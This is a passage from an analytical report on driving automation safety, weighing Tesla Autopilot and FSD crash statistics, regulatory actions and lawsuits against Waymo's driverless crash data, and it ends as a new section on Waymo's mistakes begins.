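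Automation was only one of the causes. The NTSB said the drivers over-relied on BlueCruise, but a drunk driver speeding through roadworks in an ordinary car could easily kill someone too. BlueCruise may also have kept other drunk or distracted drivers in their lanes. Two investigated crashes can't show whether BlueCruise prevents more harm than it causes, but they are unusually good evidence of how a monitoring system fails, and the NTSB found similar deficiencies in earlier investigations. The NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* lists a 2017 recommendation that Tesla and five other makers find better ways to sense whether drivers are engaged. The recommendation was still open in April 2026, though the NTSB considered the makers' response acceptable.

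### The Benavides verdict

Courts have also had to decide how much blame belongs to the driver. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The jury concluded that the design and rollout of Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. McGee, the driver, had already settled with the plaintiffs.

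Tesla replied that it shouldn't have to pay for what a distracted driver did. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla argued in a motion that the verdict "flies in the face of basic Florida tort law" and that references to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury. Judge Beth Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, finding that the evidence more than supported the verdict. An appeal is pending. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, filed a brief supporting it in July, arguing that the verdict would create a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features".

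Tesla's argument and the jury's conclusion conflict less than they appear to. McGee was plainly careless, but NHTSA maintained throughout its investigation that misuse doesn't rule out a defect if the maker could have foreseen that misuse. Research on vigilance makes inattention about as foreseeable as any human error can be. A verdict about one crash doesn't show whether Autopilot makes crashes more common.

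### California's ruling on the name

NHTSA had also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver isn't in control. Other carmakers generally use words such as "assist". California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) took this further in a case about Tesla's advertising, which from May 2021 had described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Cars with these features couldn't drive themselves then, and still couldn't when the DMV ruled.

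The California DMV announced on 16 December 2025 that Tesla's terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). An administrative law judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. The DMV permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with its use of "autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended.

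Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided the suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). A more accurate name may help new buyers understand what they have to do. It will probably help experienced owners less, because their trust comes mainly from driving thousands of miles without incident.

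## Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and its crash statistics

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can do far more than Autopilot because it also drives in cities. It stops at traffic lights, turns at junctions, goes round roundabouts, changes lanes and takes motorway exits. A neural network that Tesla trained on human driving uses images from eight cameras to choose the car's path. FSD is still a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road and correct its mistakes. The car monitors the driver with a camera and a torque sensor, and slows to a stop if the driver ignores repeated warnings.

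In July 2025 Tesla's chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, described a car on Full Self-Driving (FSD) as "10x safer", according to a May 2026 investigation of the company's statistics by Reuters (2026). Tesla's website later claimed seven times fewer major collisions than the US average. But in Tesla's own data, FSD has only about a twofold advantage over newer Teslas that people drive themselves, and much of that advantage could come from who uses FSD and when.

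### How Tesla counts

Tesla calls a collision major if it sets off an airbag or another safety device that can fire only once, and minor if it comes close to doing so. Its statistics count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was on at any time in the 5 seconds before impact. It says this allows for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take over. NHTSA's crash-reporting order uses 30 seconds.

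Tesla compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, such as AEB, with manually driven Teslas that lack them, and with the US average. The Teslas that lack these features are mostly early Model S and X cars, not new ones with the features switched off. Tesla estimates the US average by dividing all the miles Americans drive by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed.

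Federal data do not separate motorways from other roads in the way Tesla does, so Tesla calculates how crash rates differ between them when its own cars are driven manually and applies that pattern to the whole country. It estimates the number of minor US collisions in a similar way. Most of the detailed "US average" figures therefore depend on how Teslas crash and aren't an independent measure of other cars.

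### How sevenfold becomes twofold

Tesla's comparison with the US average counts airbag crashes for its own cars but crashes that need a tow truck for everyone else. The second group is broader, because many crashes that need a tow truck don't set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, redid the older comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides, which the federal data Tesla had used already included. Tesla's advantage fell from tenfold to about threefold. If the same correction applied to the newer sevenfold claim, it would fall to about twofold.

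Teslas are also newer than other cars, with an average age of 4.1 years against 12.8 for all US vehicles, according to figures cited by Reuters. Many older vehicles lack automatic emergency braking (AEB), which by itself halves rear-end crashes, so a new car should crash less often than average whether a person or software is driving.

Road type also inflates Tesla's overall safety claim. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, examines Tesla's November 2025 figures. Tesla claimed seven times fewer major collisions overall and five times fewer off highways. On highways, it reported 8.9 million miles per major collision with FSD, compared with a US average of 1.5 million, a ratio of 5.9. The overall ratio can be higher than both the highway and off-highway ratios because FSD does a larger share of its driving on highways, where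 crashes are rarer.

Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of eight studies prepared for European regulators, allows a better comparison. It covers North America from January to October 2025 and separates four classes of road. Arterials are major through roads, urban collectors are the busier streets within towns, and local roads mainly serve the addresses on them. The last row of the table combines the four classes, weighted by how much people used FSD on each.

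| Type of road | Manual, no active safety features | Manual, with active safety features | FSD | FSD compared with manual with features (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.12 | −45% (−54% to −34%) |
| Arterial | 1.39 | 0.46 | 0.14 | −69% (−78% to −55%) |
| Urban collector | 1.48 | 0.76 | 0.38 | −50% (−57% to −41%) |
| Local | 2.06 | 1.00 | 0.60 | −40% (−55% to −21%) |
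| All, in FSD's proportions | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.20 | −49% |

*Major collisions per million miles*

Old Teslas without the features would have had nearly five times as many major collisions as FSD had on the same mix of roads. Newer Teslas with a human driving would have had about twice as many as FSD. So the newer cars close about three-quarters of the gap between the old cars and FSD without using FSD.

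Road type also affects the comparison between newer Teslas. People drove 63% of their FSD miles on motorways, compared with 46% of their manual miles. FSD appears to have 61% fewer major collisions than manual driving before adjusting for road type, and 49% fewer after adjusting for it.

The remaining difference is large, and chance can't explain it. FSD had 382 major collisions in 1.9 billion miles, compared with about 753 expected at the manual rates. The comparison within Tesla's own fleet also avoids the airbag mismatch, because Tesla measures both groups with the same sensors. For this reason Tesla calls it the "most direct and statistically valid" comparison and argues that the US average merely reinforces it. Tesla is right that this comparison is better, but it still has problems.

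### What else could halve the crash rate

Drivers choose when to use FSD. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet data do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or driving difficulty, and that the results show associations rather than FSD's effect. Tesla drivers may be as selective as GM drivers, who used Super Cruise more when traffic was light.

A hypothetical example shows how much selective use could matter. Suppose a fifth of the miles on some class of road are difficult, with six times the crash rate of the easy miles, and that FSD has no effect on safety. If people used FSD only on the easy miles, its crash rate would still be half the manual rate. If they used it half as often on difficult miles as on easy ones, it would look 22% safer. Selective use could explain a lot of FSD's advantage, but it would have to be extreme to explain all of it.

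The 5-second rule is another possible source of bias. If a driver takes over because FSD is heading into trouble and crashes 6 seconds later, Tesla would count that as a manual crash. Among the crashes NHTSA examined closely in its Autopilot investigation, the rule would have missed about a fifth of those that followed an accidental switch-off. A 30-second rule would err the other way, because a bump in a car park would count against FSD even if the driver had switched it off for the last hundred metres. The time limit alone could explain FSD's advantage only if it excluded about as many crashes as it included.

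Even when investigators have the details, it can be hard to say whether the person or the system was driving. Campbell (2026) reports one such case from July in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. An override may be a rescue attempt, a mistake or an ordinary choice to drive, and all three look the same in a count of crashes.

The cars and drivers may differ as well. Tesla's FSD group includes only cars with Hardware 4, its newest computer and cameras. The manual group covers 25 billion miles in ten months, close to the whole fleet's rate of over 30 billion a year, so it must include many older cars with earlier versions of AEB. The dashboard doesn't adjust for the driver's age, and Koopman suggests that people who pay for FSD may be older, live in richer areas and drive on better roads.

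These biases multiply. Suppose selective use makes FSD's crash rate look 22% lower, the time limit excludes 20% of its crashes, and its cars and drivers would have 20% less risk even without FSD. Together, these would make FSD's crash rate look about half the manual rate (0.78 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.5), even if FSD had no effect on safety. Nobody has shown that the biases are this large, but none of the three figures is outlandish.

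The transport researcher Noah Goodall made similar adjustments to Tesla's earlier Autopilot statistics. After he allowed for road type and drivers' ages, Autopilot's apparent safety advantage largely disappeared. Tesla's new dashboard accounts for road type, which probably mattered more for Autopilot than for Full Self-Driving because people used Autopilot mainly on motorways.

Some of Koopman's other objections are weaker against the comparison between FSD and manual driving within Tesla's fleet. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes so destructive that Tesla said it received no data. Missing data makes the comparison with the US average unfair, but Tesla should also be missing data from manual crashes that destroy the transmitter. Koopman also points out that Tesla's non-highway crash rate is about three times its highway rate, while US death rates are higher on rural roads than urban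 ones. These patterns are compatible because crashes are more frequent in towns but faster and deadlier on rural roads.

People drove 4.5 times as many miles with FSD in 2025 as in 2024 and used it more on ordinary streets, yet its crash rate fell by 43% on urban collectors. The rate also fell on arterials and local roads, though those falls could be due to chance, and it did not improve on motorways. At 2024's rates, the miles driven in 2025 would have produced about 539 major collisions, but the actual number was 382, or 29% fewer. If FSD had looked safe only because drivers saved it for easy trips, its crash rate should have risen as they used it for harder ones. The fall suggests that the system, or the way people supervise it, improved.

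Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving. The dashboard makes it less likely that FSD is more dangerous, but it doesn't show whether FSD prevents half of major collisions or hardly any. Tesla could narrow that range without waiting for more crashes by comparing FSD owners who are driving manually with other owners of the same model, which would show how much safer FSD owners are without it. It could also compare the same cars on the same roads at similar times, as the Super Cruise researchers did for hard braking.

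### Evidence for European regulators

Tesla prepared the dashboard to obtain exemptions from the international rules for driver assistance. It wants FSD to start manoeuvres without prompting drivers to put their hands on the wheel, provided a camera can monitor them. It also wants the car to be able to exceed the speed limit to match surrounding traffic, and to start manoeuvres while warning an inattentive driver.

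Tesla's engineering drivers covered more than 793,000 miles with FSD in eight European countries, with no collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because North Americans driving newer Teslas by hand would average about a third of a major collision over that distance on the same mix of roads. They would have roughly a 70% chance of having none. European manual rates are lower, so a clean record would be even more likely.

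The tests on fixed routes are more informative about what FSD can do. Tesla ran more than 230,000 tests of individual situations in six cities and reported no safety-critical events. FSD passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests, so it failed about 77. However, trained staff supervised the tests, and ordinary owners may watch less closely.

Tesla also presents evidence that owners stay attentive. Only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America came within 7 seconds of a warning from the driver-monitoring system. But this measures warnings rather than attention, and the BlueCruise crashes showed that the two can differ. Tesla also reports 74% to 84% fewer automatic emergency braking activations with FSD than with manual driving. That should mean fewer near-collisions, although the difference could partly reflect the easier conditions in which people use FSD.

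The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, assessed Tesla's submission favourably. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* notes that the RDW's decision could influence approval across Europe. This assessment deserves some weight because Tesla had to provide more than a marketing claim. But a system can be safe enough to approve under supervision without being seven times, or even twice, as safe as a human driver.

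### Running red lights and turning into oncoming traffic

FSD drives through junctions, so it can fail in ways that cruise control cannot. On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.88 million Teslas after finding 58 reports of FSD breaking traffic laws. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes cars that ran red lights, crossed into oncoming lanes or tried to turn the wrong way onto a road despite the signs.

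In six crashes, a Tesla on FSD ran a red light and collided with other vehicles. Some of the cars seem to have stopped properly and then moved off while the light was still red. This is particularly hard to supervise because a driver whose car has stopped correctly has little reason to expect it to start again. A car accelerating at 2 metres per second squared travels about 9 metres in 3 seconds, which may put it in the path of crossing traffic before the driver reacts.

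NHTSA is therefore investigating whether FSD's unexpected manoeuvres prevent drivers from supervising it, as well as whether it obeys the law. Several of the incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla has since taken action there. Repeated failures in one place suggest a specific weakness in the software. Such a weakness may be easier to fix than scattered human errors, but every car with that software may make the same mistake.

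By December 2025 NHTSA had counted at least 80 alleged violations, from 62 driver complaints, 14 Tesla reports and four media accounts, according to EVMagz. Publicity about an investigation encourages people to complain, so the rise does not show that violations became more frequent. Tesla had until 19 January 2026 to answer the agency's questions, and NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for one answer to 23 February. The investigation was still active in late May, and NHTSA does not appear to have upgraded or closed it since.

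Nine former Tesla employees who had labelled video to train FSD described similar problems to Reuters. They said it still struggled with basic tasks such as stopping for school buses. Some said they had seen drivers take over at the last second when it failed to recognise pedestrians on a crossing. Reuters did not see the videos, and the employees' accounts can't show how rare such mistakes are because their job was to review them.

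They also observed that each update improved some of FSD's driving behaviours and made others worse, which bears more directly on whether FSD reduces harm or relocates it. Screens in the office showed how far cars went between interventions, and one former employee said the figure would "go up and down like the stock market". This is compatible with the improvement in Tesla's yearly crash rates, but owners can't assume an update makes FSD better at everything they have learned to trust it with.

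### Glare, fog and late warnings

NHTSA's investigation of FSD in poor visibility concerns the system's failure to detect when its cameras can't see well enough. In mid-2021, Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone. It added software to detect when glare, fog or dust had degraded the images, so the car could warn its driver.

NHTSA began investigating FSD's performance in poor visibility in October 2024 after four crashes, and upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that the software did not detect the poor visibility, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. In further crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

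Tesla's analysis suggested that an update to the warning software might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not yet know which cars had the update. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that a new way of processing camera data eliminated the glare problem, and NHTSA is now asking for the tests behind that claim.

Someone driving into low sun notices the glare and can slow down, while someone supervising FSD may notice it too but has to guess whether it is impairing the cameras. NHTSA believes the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities.

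The engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million cars, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. Such an analysis can take up to 18 months. When NHTSA (2026) opened the analysis, it listed six more recent incidents for review. In a letter dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency demanded documents related to an internal Tesla paper called "Radar Saves Us" and asked how Tesla defines "regressions", a term the company often uses in its documents about the system's performance. NHTSA does not appear to have ordered a recall or closed the case by early December.

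The two investigations allow a rough comparison of new failures with the crashes FSD may prevent. Tesla's figures imply 371 fewer major collisions in ten months of 2025 than under manual driving. If all 23 crashes in the two investigations were major, happened in those months and would not have happened under human control, then FSD prevented 394 crashes and added 23, an offset share of 6%. But if FSD's true net benefit were only 5%, or about 20 crashes, the same 23 would give a share of 53%. The real number of added crashes could also be much higher, since NHTSA knows only about those that someone reported. Tesla told the agency that data limits had kept it from identifying FSD crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting.

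### The record count of May 2026

Tesla reported 207 crashes involving its driver-assistance systems for May 2026, more than for any earlier month. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026) also counts 826 for the first half of the year, up from 476 in the same months of 2025. Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, considers FSD the most capable Level 2 system on sale but argues that its improvement has made drivers complacent and led to record numbers of crashes.

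Complacency is a danger, as the arithmetic of failures and missed failures showed, but these numbers are not evidence of it because they come without mileage. Counts without mileage can mislead, as the previous year's figures show. Tesla's reports rose by 77% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, from 269 to 476, while miles driven with FSD on Hardware 4 rose fivefold, from 186 million to 928 million, according to Tesla's dashboard.

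Dividing one set of numbers by the other wouldn't give a valid rate either, because the 207 crashes include some with Autopilot and some with FSD, in both older and newer cars. The public can't separate them because Tesla redacts the software version. Tesla has also redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its 3,763 reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. Hill and Parkinson (2026) ran into the same obstacle in November in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. The records show that one of the systems was reportedly on in three more fatal crashes, but they don't show what it did.

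Monthly totals also change as late reports arrive. NHTSA's latest release added 139 crashes to the 68 already counted for May. Tesla did not report one fatal FSD crash from November 2023 until June 2024. In August 2025 NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of late reports, some of which Tesla had submitted in a single batch. Tesla blamed a data collection problem that it said it had fixed. The 2025 change in the reporting rules lowers the totals, since a crash no longer counts merely because a car needed towing. The rise in reports would probably have been larger under the old rules.

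Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal urged NHTSA to make companies report mileage, road type and the methods behind their safety claims. In their letter, which Senator Markey's office (2026) published on 16 June, they also asked for reports of incidents without a crash, such as a car passing a stopped school bus. Their criticisms of Tesla's statistics come largely from Reuters and Koopman, so the letter isn't independent confirmation of them. But the proposal would address the main gap in the evidence.

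NHTSA declined to add mileage to the order, but a few weeks later, in its July letter in the visibility case, it asked Tesla for total miles in each month since July 2024, separately for FSD, Autopilot, other cruise control and manual driving. With those figures and the unredacted crash reports, the agency could calculate the crash rates that outsiders can't, although it would still have to allow for where and when people use each system.

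Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions about its statistics. NHTSA referred Reuters' questions about the safety claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising. The commission declined to comment and has brought no enforcement action against Tesla.

### What insurers' data can show

Insurers have a financial reason to find out whether FSD works, and their claims include crashes in which no airbag deployed. Koopman cites IIHS figures in which Teslas have unimpressive records for injury and medical claims. These figures are a useful check on the claim that Teslas are the safest cars on the road, but they are little help in judging FSD because they cover all driving in each model, with or without FSD.

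Even a large effect from FSD would be hard to find in such totals. FSD on Hardware 4 accounted for about 7% of the miles in Tesla's comparison with newer manually driven cars. If it halved major collisions on those miles, the combined total would fall by only about 3%. Differences between owners or in repair costs could easily hide a drop that small.

To measure FSD's effect, an insurer would need to know how many miles each customer drove with it and whether it was on before each crash. Tesla sells insurance and has both kinds of data. Koopman suggests that Tesla could use its insurance records to estimate injury and death rates. Tesla leaves these rates out of its public statistics on the grounds that a car's sensors can't tell whether someone was hurt.

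## Waymo's driverless cars

Tesla's crash statistics are hard to interpret because drivers choose when to use the system and take over when it performs poorly. Waymo's taxis have no one in the driver's seat, so the software drives in both easy and difficult traffic. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and other cities, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

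### What changes when nobody supervises

In a supervised car, the driver can catch a software failure before it causes a crash. A driverless car has no such backup, so its software has to be much more reliable from the start. But it also has no driver to become complacent as the software improves.

Waymo makes driving easier for its software by limiting where its cars go. Until the end of 2024, the cars carried no passengers on freeways without a human driver, and none of Waymo's main cities gets much snow. When a car encounters a confusing situation, it can contact a remote worker, who helps it interpret the scene while the software keeps driving. Waymo says an outside audit found that this arrangement follows the industry's best practices.

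Waymo also operates the cars, so it has to report their crashes to NHTSA and deal with claims that would normally go to a driver. Tesla could argue in court that a careless driver was to blame, but Waymo can blame only its own technology or somebody outside its control. That gives Waymo a strong reason to prevent crashes, but also a reason to favour the car in its crash reports, which researchers depend on.

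### How IIHS cut 736 crashes to 64

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers between 2021 and 2024. IIHS, which US insurers fund, paid for the study, but Waymo supplied the mileage and the descriptions of its crashes. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for making such comparisons fairly.

The main difficulty was that companies had to report almost any contact under NHTSA's order, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. The researchers started with 1,692 reports from all companies testing or running Level 4 vehicles, which came to 977 incidents after they removed duplicates. They cut these to 736 by excluding incidents that happened off public roads, weren't really crashes or occurred while a human was driving, along with two without a usable description.

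For each of the 736 crashes, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577. They kept the "maybe" cases to avoid making the cars look safer than they were, which gave 159 crashes, or 22% of the total. Of these, 89 involved Waymos, and 64 of those Waymos were driverless.

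Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, excluding freeways.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
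| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95% interval for the overall reduction runs from 60% to 75%. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove gives a reduction of 67%, so the mix of cities hardly affects the result. The Austin figure means almost nothing because it is based on so few crashes. Waymo had two there, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate.

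Waymo's 35% reduction in San Francisco has a rough interval of 4% to 58%, so the advantage there is probably real but could be small. The comparison may understate that advantage, because the human figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the crowded city itself, where human drivers probably crash more often. The Phoenix comparison may overstate Waymo's advantage, because Arizona counts crashes with as little as $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, which raises the human rate.

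#### Could the researchers have excluded too many crashes?

The result depends heavily on the judgement about calling the police. Driverless Waymos were in 372 of the 736 crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. Comparing the raw reports with police data therefore makes Waymo look dangerous.

To match the human rate, Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes instead of 64. That would mean the researchers wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 crashes they dropped, or nearly half, which seems unlikely. In their own check, the reports mentioned police involvement in 16% of the crashes coded "no", 42% of those coded "maybe" and 68% of those coded "yes". If those percentages hold for driverless Waymos, the police were involved in about 83 of their crashes, which gives a rate 59% below the human one.

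### Waymo's own figures

Waymo announced in September 2026 that its driverless cars had covered more than 270 million miles by the end of June. On its safety website, Waymo estimates that they had 841 fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. It also estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

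Waymo's own researchers developed the method. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano et al., 2025) applied it to 56.7 million miles, divided crashes into eleven types, and found the largest reduction at intersections. Waymo's current figures show the same pattern over nearly five times the distance. The table below covers crashes that injured anyone.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
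|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo estimates the expected numbers from police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates, again excluding freeways. It raises the injury figures to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

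That last step greatly affects the comparison. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' figure for the wider area is 1.27. Unreported crashes explain less than a third of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest presumably comes from comparing Waymo with drivers on busy city streets instead of those in the whole region. Waymo's choice is reasonable, since its cars drive on those streets.

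A comparison deliberately unfavorable to Waymo gives some idea of the minimum benefit. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, including every alleged injury. That is 55% lower than Teoh and colleagues' human rate of about 1.5, which is not corrected for location or unreported crashes. The 82% figure may be too high, but a badly chosen benchmark alone would not account for the whole advantage.

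Neither comparison adjusts for the time of day. Waymo's taxis run through the night, when human drivers crash more often per mile. In the IIHS study, 41% of the Waymo crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones. Both comparisons may therefore somewhat understate how safe Waymo is relative to human drivers.

### Insurance claims against newer cars

Waymo's cars are also newer than average and have modern brakes and sensors, so part of the benefit might have little to do with driverless operation. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, examines this using liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re did the study together, in what Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* describes as a "non-paid partnership". Neither company is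 a disinterested judge of driverless cars, though a reinsurer loses money if it underestimates risk.

Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, according to Coverager's *Waymo releases new study with Swiss Re*. Its claim rates were 88% and 92% lower, respectively, than those of human drivers in general. Waymo (2024) reports that they were also 86% and 90% lower than those of people driving 2018 to 2021 models with features such as automatic emergency braking.

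The two sets of figures imply that the newer cars had only about 14% fewer property damage claims than the average car, which is close to what HLDI found for Mazdas with early automatic braking. So the age of Waymo's cars can't explain much of its advantage. The injury result is based on only two claims, but about 25 would have been expected, and a rough 95% interval for the reduction is 71% to 99%.

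As with the Mazdas, liability claims leave out most crashes in which the car is hit from behind. The Swiss Re study is therefore good evidence that Waymos are at fault in few crashes, but it can't show whether they make other drivers crash into them.

### Hits from behind

Crashes in which another driver runs into a Waymo make up a large part of the total. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was hurt or an airbag deployed. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Half of those Waymos had stopped at a red light or stop sign.

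Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied the mix of crashes across all companies with driverless cars. Jang, whose paper lists no institution, used a language model to sort the companies' crash descriptions into the categories used in a national sample of police reports. This method doesn't require mileage data, so it can include companies that publish none, but about four-fifths of the driverless crashes still involved Waymos.

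Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, at 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, depending on which crashes Jang counted as reportable. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, the driverless share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. The second result is less certain because federal reports have no field for checking how well the model identified these crashes.

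In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them. Among human drivers, the two are equally common. Jang based the estimate on the recorded points of contact because the language model's classifications matched them in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the driverless car hit the vehicle ahead, perhaps because the model relied on the operator's account.

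NHTSA's analysts found an even more lopsided pattern among reported crashes of all severities, with the automated car in front in 97% of rear-end crashes (Wiacek, 2026, *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*).

These changes in the mix of crashes don't on their own show whether rear-end crashes became more common. In Waymo's table, rear-end crashes rise from 17% to 48% of all injury crashes, while their number falls by half.

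If harm had moved to the drivers behind, they should hit Waymos more often than they hit human-driven cars. Teoh and colleagues found 13 two-vehicle crashes in which a Waymo was hit from behind, compared with about 22 expected at the human rate. That is a 40% reduction, but the 95% interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher. Waymos hit the vehicle ahead twice, compared with 22 expected, a 91% reduction.

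Waymo's larger dataset looks less favourable on this point. In a rear-end crash between two human drivers, one is hit from behind by the other, so human drivers should be the ones hit in about half of the 169 expected crashes, or 85. If Jang's ratio applies to Waymo's 88 crashes, the Waymo was hit from behind in about 78 of them, and if Waymos hardly ever hit anyone, it was hit in nearly all 88. Waymos therefore seem to get hit from behind, with injuries, about as often as human drivers do, and the 48% fall comes almost entirely from Waymos running into other vehicles less often.

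The rate didn't rise, which is some evidence against relocation but doesn't rule it out. We might have expected the rate to fall, because a careful driver who brakes early and smoothly should be easier to follow than an average one. Some crashes also suggest that Waymos surprise people. In Phoenix in December 2025, another vehicle hit a Waymo that had braked for a dog. Another Waymo stopped because it detected an emergency vehicle that may not have existed. But in Wiacek's data, only 9% of the driverless cars that other vehicles hit from behind were slowing down, while 78% had already stopped.

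The offset is small even on the most pessimistic assumption, that a human driver would have avoided all 88 of these crashes. Waymo would then have prevented 929 injury crashes and added 88, for an offset share of 9%. The share would be 28% with the harsh human benchmark of 1.5 crashes per million miles.

#### Who gets hurt

The people inside Waymos have gained the most. Waymo's rate of crashes that set off an airbag in its own car was 95% lower than the rate for human drivers. Subtracting these from all airbag crashes leaves those in which only someone else's airbag deployed. Waymo's rate for those was 56% lower, at 0.24 per million miles compared with 0.55 for human drivers, so people in other vehicles also benefited, but less.

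In serious Waymo crashes, the victim is often the driver of the other vehicle. In June 2026 a fast-moving SUV swerved across two lanes in Scottsdale, Arizona, and hit a Waymo waiting at a red light. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the federal report, which records serious injuries to the SUV's driver. Because the Waymo was stopped, it seems unlikely to have relocated harm to that driver.

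### Empty cars and extra driving

Driverless taxis often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to hurt in a crash. About half of the driverless Waymos in the IIHS study's 64 crashes were empty. Jang found that someone was injured in 44% of reportable crashes when the driverless car had passengers, but in only 14% when it was empty. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human crashes.

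Empty cars can't explain the whole reduction in injuries, since airbag crashes fell by the same 82% and an airbag can deploy in an empty car. But a private car wouldn't drive those empty miles. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, its injury crash rate would be 1.35 per million miles with a passenger, 64% below Waymo's human benchmark.

Driverless taxis could also add traffic by attracting people who would otherwise have walked or taken a bus. Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% for its service to increase crashes, which it considers unrealistic, but a better test is the share of its miles that replace human driving. With an 82% lower crash rate, Waymo reduces the number of crashes if that share is more than 18%. With the IIHS figure of 68%, the threshold is 32%. Waymo probably exceeds both thresholds, because many of its passengers would otherwise have driven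 or taken a taxi, but neither study measured how they would have travelled.

### School buses, a child and closed roads

Crash rates include only failures that end in a collision. Waymos have also made mistakes that human drivers rarely make or would have corrected quickly.

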